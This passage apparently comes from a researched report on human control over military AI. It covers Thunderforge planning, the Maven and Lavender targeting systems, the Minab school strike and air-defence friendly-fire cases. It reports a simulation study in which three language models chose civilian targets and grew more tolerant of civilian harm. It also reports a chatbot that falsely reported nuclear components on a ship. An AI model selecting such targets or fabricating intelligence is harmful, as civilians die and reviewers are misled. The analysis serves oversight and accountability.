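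The Indo-Pacific command then prepared to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. By October 2026 both commands were using the technology for planning and simulation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item. According to the item, AI agents built a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. It also cites a test in which teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results at least as good.

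The 36% figure should be read with caution. The item describes an e-book by Scale AI, the main contractor, and identifies the tester only as a leading defence research organisation. Mission analysis is an early step in which staff work out what their task requires, but an advertisement for the e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same percentage to "strategic and operational planning time". The test as described does not support so broad a claim.

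If one system drafts a plan and also builds the simulation that tests it, the same wrong assumption about the enemy can affect both. For example, software that underestimates the range of an air defence missile may route aircraft too close to the launcher, and its simulation may then show them all surviving. A staff officer is more likely to expose the error by using separate intelligence to set the enemy's capabilities in the simulation than by reading the final score.

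### Language models and civilian harm

Thunderforge relies partly on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three such models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, chose targets. The models played countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions and chose their actions turn by turn.

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. All three models broke this rule by selecting civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall also used a simulated casualty value to measure the models' tolerance for civilian harm. The average value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

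These numbers are no basis for predicting what a military planning system would do today. Newer models have replaced the three tested, which were general-purpose and not adapted for military use. The tested models chose actions themselves, with no staff to reject a strike. The study compared them with one another rather than with officers facing the same crises.

The differences between models still matter for human control because officials who choose a model also choose how readily it proposes attacks that could harm civilians, possibly long before a commander states any limits. The rise over time is a separate concern. Staff would probably notice a plan to bomb a school, but they might miss a slight daily increase in the expected harm to civilians, especially if they compare the plans only with one another. A fixed limit on expected civilian casualties, or a regular comparison with the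 first day's plans, would make this increase easier to see.

### The options nobody sees

A commander who chooses among three software-generated plans can weigh them carefully and still know nothing about the plans the software left out. The invented example below has four plans, scored from 0 to 10 (higher is better). The program combines the scores and shows the commander only the top three plans.

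| Plan | Speed | Safety of own crews | Safety of civilians | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 30%, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

With the first set of weights, the commander sees plans A, C and B, which are all fast and fairly dangerous for civilians. Plan D ranks last and is not shown, though it ranks first with the second set. The commander might well prefer D, but would have to know that it exists, or at least that the program gave speed half the total weight. The commander cannot learn either fact by approving or rejecting A, B and C.

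Human staffs leave out options too. They have time to develop only a few plans, and they may drop one because they think the commander will dislike it. Software could help because it can examine hundreds. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the team considered and why it rejected an idea, and another officer may object. With a program, the commander can find this out only if the designers made it keep the rejected plans and the reasons. If many headquarters use the same program, they may all miss the same kind of option.

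Some remedies are simple. The software could show the best plan under each of several sets of weights, or include a plan that differs sharply from the top-ranked ones. Staff could sketch their own plan before looking at the machine's. These measures take time. A planner can usually find an hour in the 72-hour cycle, but finding time is harder when a target will disappear in six minutes.

### Putting human intent in earlier

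In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion essay in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano propose a more ambitious remedy. They call the usual promise of human approval before a strike "as obvious as it is wrong", arguing that by then algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person little choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software as limits and weights that apply throughout. In the invented example, the commander would set the weight for civilian safety before the program ranked any plans, and plan D would reach the screen.

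The essay expresses this idea mathematically, using a form borrowed from signal processing. It treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), where *f* is the frequency of change. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and political limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo, and the result, S(*f*), is what the system actually does. A commander who wanted a cautious operation would turn down the high frequencies, so that the system kept to the plan and passed up sudden opportunities.

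This is only a sketch of a method. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a choice such as which bridge to attack, or how to turn a sentence of a commander's guidance into values of W. In the text they define S as the system's behaviour, but in the caption to their diagram they call it supervisory constraints. They are now trying to apply fuzzy logic, a form of mathematics in which statements can be partly true, but their essay includes no test with commanders or software.

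A deeper objection is that nobody can write down intent for every situation in advance. Developments Today, a website that summarised the proposal, notes that a commander's intent can be ambiguous or disputed and that battlefield conditions change. Armies turned to command by intent when they outgrew their communications, according to *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024). They have long faced the same problem, and mission command works because subordinates can interpret an order. An officer told to destroy a fuel depot within two days would probably call headquarters on learning that refugees had moved into it. Software given only a deadline and a list of protected buildings may have nothing that would trigger a similar query.

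The Air Force has begun to include such changes in its experiments. In the July 2026 DASH scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the exercise, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The article does not report how well the tools handled the change or how many of their plans were workable.

The objection is weaker for planning than for a weapon already in flight. A planner who learns about the refugees can add a limit and have new plans within minutes, provided the software accepts that kind of limit. Setting intent early and approving the plan late also help catch different mistakes. Weights set at the start can bring plan D to the commander's attention, which a final yes or no cannot do. A person who reviews the plan just before the order goes out may know about refugees who arrived after the commander set the weights. Commanders could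 also give each written limit an expiry time and list the events that should send a plan back to them, such as civilians arriving at a target or a change in the rules of engagement.

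## Human review of targets proposed by AI

A plan sets out what a commander wants to achieve, but people still have to choose which buildings and vehicles to attack. US forces now do much of that work with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of users at roughly 80,000.

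### How Maven turns data into a strike

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024 and has since added more. Maven's inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. Analysts used to collect such material from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimates that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could spend more time checking each target, or their commanders could ask for more targets.

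Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, search the video and satellite images. When a model finds a possible target, a labelled yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst then reviews the label. CSIS describes this step as quick and straightforward and calls it "validating", but "confirming" is a safer word because the step is a much smaller task than validating a target in the targeting cycle.

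Reviewers need to check the labels that AI gives to objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. At those rates, people who accepted its labels without looking would have done worse than people who identified the objects themselves, though the models have probably improved since then.

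A target can enter the system in two ways. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects something the software has just detected, which suits vehicles and other moving targets. Staff can also load sites already on file and have the software recommend which to strike and when. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that fixed sites such as bases mostly come from lists that Central Command has built up over decades. For these sites, the software may be working from a judgment that somebody made years ago.

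Once the user has a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or other units that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in the 2026 war, Maven also produced courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers were slow, but some may also have given another person a chance to object to the target.

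Maven has also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which is now in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Users can ask Claude questions in ordinary language, have it summarise documents, and request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

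These functions change what a reviewer sees. A yellow box appears on top of the picture, so the reviewer can compare the two, but a summary replaces the documents, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing or made up. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a separate case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

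People confirm the label, select the target, choose a unit and order the strike. Vetting and validation belong after target selection and before the strike order. They may take place outside the software, in the boards and legal reviews of the targeting cycle, and Palantir lists "target management" among Maven's functions. But CSIS describes a demonstration that runs from detection to strike order without anyone asking whether the target is lawful.

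### Four decisions behind one click

In a hypothetical case, a drone flies over a port town, and the software draws a box around a vehicle behind a warehouse and labels it "missile launcher". An attack would then require four decisions.

| Decision | Question | Evidence that could change the answer | What a correct "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the label | Is the object a missile launcher? | A sharper picture, another angle, a second sensor | Whose it is, and what else is at the site |
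| Vetting the intelligence | Does it belong to the enemy, and do civilians use the warehouse? | Recent images, intercepted messages, local reports, public records | Whether an attack would be lawful and useful |
| Validating the target | Do the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims allow an attack? | Legal advice, the commander's guidance, an estimate of civilian harm | Whether to attack now, and with what |
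| Ordering the strike | Should this unit attack it now with this weapon? | Who is near the launcher at this moment | What may change before impact |

An imagery analyst can answer the first question in seconds by looking at the picture, but no amount of looking will show that a charity has rented the warehouse. The analyst may also lack the authority to decide whether the attack is worth the risk to people nearby. If the screen shows the launcher, a ranked list of aircraft and a button to order the strike, a person who presses the button answers "yes" to all four questions, and the record of that click cannot show whether anyone considered the middle two.

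A correct AI label can still lead to a disputed strike, as it did in Syria in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

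Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether the men inside posed a threat. Without Maven, the commander might not have known about the vehicle, so better detection created a decision that somebody had to make during a raid. Shabibi argues more broadly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to the system's advocates, although a rise in civilian deaths after its introduction would not prove that Maven caused it, since deaths also depend on the number and location of strikes.

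### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human review had become a formality concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war the army used Lavender to rate how likely people were to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from testing a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

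If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex would catch the women among them but none of the men. The content of the check mattered as much as its length. Spending two minutes instead of 20 seconds confirming that a target was male would have been no better, but a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on the evidence behind the rating might have noticed a mistaken phone number.

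The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting supported the officers' separate claim that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules. The figures for review time and Lavender's error rate still rest on what the officers told Abraham.

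### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), satellite images show that between February and September 2016 a new inner wall separated the school from the base and a new entrance opened onto the street. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

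The American target records still listed the building as part of the base. In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the site had changed. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people planning the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, explains that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, warned in 2020 of the system's long-standing problems.

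Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the pitch and the painted playground already existed. Old imagery was clearly a problem, but if these dates are right, a careful look at it might still have raised doubts. Reviewers who expect to see part of a naval base may only check that the building is still standing.

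When the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data are out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify them with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). Three sources told CNN that officials had also received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on Iranian targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Officials were told that these targets "needed to be re-vetted" (Pearls and Irritations, *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*). They nevertheless added the proposed targets to a strike list shortly before the attack.

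Staff then fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, according to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Officers at Central Command reportedly worked out the coordinates from the old entry without checking whether it was current. The process also includes military lawyers, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, points out that a legal review based on the same entry would not have exposed the mistake. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut sharply, did not review the site.

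It is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. But the warnings CNN reported suggest that at least some targets had not been vetted recently. If vetting did take place, the reviewers missed a school that a Google Maps search would have shown.

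There may have been one more chance to intervene, between the first missile and the second. Just Security describes three missiles arriving in succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) mentions only two missiles. Either way, it is not known whether anyone looked at the effect of the first missile before the second arrived, or whether the military had programmed the whole attack in advance.

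#### How many people died

Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. Crust News reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The count lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many early reports described a girls' school. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, says a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two US strikes. Of those deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for Minab.

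Other reports gave higher numbers. An NPR report on Michigan Public's website (2026) gave at least 165 civilian deaths, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gave at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. Even the figures credited to Iranian state media differ. The Associated Press cites 168 dead in all, while a report carried by the American television station KEYT cites 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, a group that records victims by name and age, documented the deaths of more than 100 schoolchildren, as it explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

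#### What investigators have found

A preliminary US inquiry concluded in March that American forces were probably responsible for the Iran school strike and had relied on outdated target data. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Crust News, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to the same reporting, the report's main findings were that the intelligence was flawed, the imagery was out of date and there was too much reliance on AI.

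The UN mission published its own conclusions in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It determined that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base. It found that the attackers were reckless, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk that the target was civilian and went ahead. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, which could suggest a stronger finding, that planners knew children were inside. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

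### Database error, haste and the part AI played

Within three weeks of the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. They also said that an internet search could have prevented the disaster and that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake. Crootof also holds the Pentagon responsible and recalls earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. Armed forces have also attacked the wrong building without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

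Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

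US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and officials told Bloomberg that this pace left less time for additional confirmation. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Hudson (2026) objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon is shortening the path from data to strike without a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

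The database entry had been wrong for about ten years, and at least some of the reviews that missed it probably took place without the pressure of an approaching war, so speed cannot explain how the error began. Haste better explains why nobody caught it at the end. Re-checking every old entry would have taken time, and officials reportedly heard that it was necessary and went ahead anyway. The database and the pace can therefore both be to blame. People who blame the database want better records and more automated checks, while people who blame the pace want commanders to approve fewer targets at a time.

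It is also not certain that AI would have avoided the mistake. Albergotti reports that human reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that if they notice an anomaly they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. That software might well have detected the wall and the pitch. But reviewers who had only the old entry would have seen no anomaly and so had no reason to request the comparison. Running it on every target by default would have been more useful.

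By September, the evidence gave less support to the view that AI had played no part. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, and that some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the software was not at fault, users who wrongly expected it to flag such problems could have checked less carefully themselves.

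The public still does not know whether the school would have been on the first day's list without Maven, why the system recommended it, or whether the screen showed how old the entry was. It is also not publicly known whether a language model processed the file, who approved the target, or how long that person spent on it. Just Security notes that officials considered it unlikely that an AI tool had caused the error, and suggests that software may instead have given an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible and fits the reports of overreliance, but nobody has published evidence of how the recommendation affected the people who read it.

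### What makes approval a real check

Several people had some part in approving the Minab target, and most of them apparently relied on the same entry. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a mistake. If they work from separate evidence and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three read the same wrong entry and check nothing else, the chance can stay close to 20%, even if more reviewers approve the target in the same way.

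At least one reviewer should therefore start from something other than the proposal. That person could receive a recent image without the label and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the entry. After the strike, Palantir added software features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts would also like an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. This would bring in evidence from outside the military's records, whereas a second program that re-read the same entry would add very little.

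Evidence also has to be recent, and the reviewer needs to see how old it is. A target entry could show the date somebody last checked how the building was used, separately from the date of the last review. At Minab, repeated reviews could make the entry look well tested even though nobody had corrected it. After a set period, the software could stop recommending a site until an analyst had examined new images. Users would also need to know exactly what the software checks, so that they do not again rely on it for a warning it was never built to give.

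The time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. A few seconds may be enough to confirm a label on a clear picture, but vetting a building means opening the file, looking at recent images and perhaps calling another agency. A commander who wants every target vetted this thoroughly has to limit how many each reviewer receives. Otherwise reviewers will open some files and approve the rest on trust, and the commander will be unable to tell which targets they checked.

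Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a target. The people who warned that old Iranian targets needed re-vetting seem to have had good information, but their warnings did not keep the targets off the list. An objection should hold a target back until someone answers it with new evidence, and the objector's superiors should not treat the delay as a failure. A target should also be held back when nobody has had time to re-check its entry. A fixed building, unlike a mobile launcher, will usually still be there the next day, so it can come off the first day's list and wait.

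## Approval or veto at weapon release

The crew of a ship under missile attack may have a minute to decide whether to fire, and sometimes only a few seconds. Air defence is therefore the best case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person. Air defence crews have also mistaken airliners and friendly aircraft for threats.

### Who may fire

Release authority is the power to order an attack on a particular target. Within the rules of engagement, commanders decide how far down the chain of command to delegate it. In US air defence it starts with an area air defence commander. According to US Air Force doctrine, this commander manages the battle with three tools and can delegate each. Warning conditions describe how likely an enemy attack is. Weapons control status sets how sure crews must be before they fire. Fire control orders start or stop particular attacks.

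Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* describes three settings for weapons control status. Under "hold", crews may fire only if they are under attack or receive a formal order. Under "tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The choice matters most for an unidentified aircraft, which crews may shoot at under "free" but not under "tight". A commander might order "free" while no friendly aircraft are flying and change to "tight" before any take off. "Weapons hold" is easy to confuse with "hold fire", the fire control order to stop an attack at once.

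These limits make an exception for self-defence, which can undo them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. If a battery's computer misclassified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew therefore had authority to shoot at it.

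### Five weapons compared

| Weapon | What it attacks | How people control the release |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft | Approval or veto, depending on the mode the crew select |
| Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers | Missiles and aircraft | Approval or veto; crews can enter rules for automatic fire in advance |
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on ships | Missiles and aircraft within about 2 km | Veto, once the crew switch it to automatic |
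| Iron Dome | Rockets heading for Israeli towns and bases | Approval |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | People | Disputed |

The Patriot air defence system has two modes, according to a psychologist who began working with it in the late 1970s and described them for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but the operators stay in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery can fire unless its crew intervene, which made this mode a much bigger step beyond earlier systems.

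The Washington Times (2024), drawing on a US Army journal, gives Iron Dome as an example of a human-in-the-loop system. The system detects a rocket and predicts its path, and a person then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The newspaper contrasts this with weapons on US Navy ships that can detect, track and attack anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without an order from anyone. Phalanx, a last line of defence, fits that description. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its final 2 km in under seven seconds.

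Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1 to guard the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Its software treats anyone in the zone as an enemy and uses voice recognition to check for an access code. If the person does not give the code, the options are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. An operator can override the gun and speak to the person through its audio system. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically at people it detected. The gun can therefore work in veto mode if the study is right, but only in approval mode if the company is right.

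If an operator fails to respond, a real missile gets through in approval mode, and a mistaken shot goes ahead in veto mode. An operator who does respond may still see little of the evidence behind the computers' conclusions. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot's control station displays those conclusions as icons. An operator can therefore approve a conclusion after seeing only the icon for a missile.

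### How long the crew have

A short calculation gives the decision window for air defence. Suppose a threat flies straight at a ship at speed *v*, and the ship's radar detects it at distance *R*. The crew want to destroy it no closer than distance *d*, so that debris or a late explosion does no harm. The threat takes (*R* − *d*)/*v* to reach that point. An interceptor flying at speed *u* takes *d*/*u* to get there, so the crew must launch that much earlier. They also need a time *c* to track and classify the object before there is anything to decide. What remains is the window:

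(*R* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *c*

The numbers in this example are invented. A ship's radar detects a missile at 25 km, roughly where one skimming the waves might rise above the horizon. Tracking and classifying it take 10 seconds. The interceptor must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship and flies at 600 m/s, so it needs 5 seconds to reach that distance. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 73 seconds to cover the first 22 km, which leaves the crew about 58 seconds to decide. At 1,000 m/s the missile takes 22 seconds, which leaves them 7.

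| Speed of threat | One missile, detected at 25 km | One missile, detected at 50 km | Four at once, detected at 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 58 seconds | 142 seconds | About 15 seconds each |
| 1,000 m/s | 7 seconds | 32 seconds | Less than 2 seconds each |

The last column assumes that one person handles the four missiles in turn. If the launcher needs 2 seconds between shots, the limit is tighter still, because the fourth interceptor leaves 6 seconds after the first. Against the faster missiles, the crew must then approve the first launch within 1 second. They could approve all four launches together and have the full 7 seconds, but they would be checking the group rather than each track and could easily miss a friendly aircraft among the four.

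Earlier detection adds more time than changing anything else in the formula. Against the faster missile, doubling the interceptor's speed adds 2.5 seconds and halving the classification time adds 5, while detecting the missile at 50 km adds 25. A radar aircraft overhead can detect it at that range because its radar reaches past the ship's horizon. Detection at 25 km leaves no window against anything faster than about 1,470 m/s, which includes every hypersonic missile.

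In veto mode, the time a supervisor has to object depends on how long the weapon is set to wait before firing. If it fires as soon as the computer has classified the threat, the supervisor has no time to object. If it waits until the last useful moment, the supervisor has the full 58 or 7 seconds, but the ship loses the chance of a second shot after a miss.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent radio warnings but received no answer. The captain then approved the launch of two missiles, which shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

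Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the Aegis system had worked as designed. Its data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending and picking up speed, as an attacker might. Fogarty attributed these errors to stress and to people unconsciously fitting data to the attack they expected. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had, most of which came by word of mouth from the crew.

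### Patriot in Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The aircraft had just begun its descent when a symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as a friend, got no reply, and fired. They had about one minute to decide.

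The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq had. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

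The inquiry also found that waiting would probably have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed their rules. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

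The battery was also operating "autonomously", here meaning largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that used the word in the same sense when it urged commanders to "avoid autonomous fire units". The briefing separately recommended operating Patriot manually rather than automatically.

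A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board found too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents, but identified three broad weaknesses: poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles.

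When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by this much, a missing reply alone is weak evidence of an enemy. If, hypothetically, identification equipment had failed on one flight in a thousand, 41 friendly flights would not have replied, along with nine missiles. More than four in five of the objects that did not reply would then have been friendly. A real crew would also consider speed, height and direction.

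### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the jets returned to land, the cruiser fired at two of them within about a minute, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

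They had taken the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, so the jets appeared on screen as unknown, and that the shift that had just taken over did not know about the fault. Some on board believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes and that its combat team did not understand when the jets would return. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and a radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

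The Navy's investigators nevertheless blamed the captain's judgment. They wrote that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the list of faults. Passages from the investigation in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* suggest that the investigators thought the captain could have understood the faults and allowed for them, which may explain the discrepancy. The captain left the ship in January 2025, in what the Navy called a scheduled change of command, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025).

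The wider findings concern the people around the captain. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up firmly to stop a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group.

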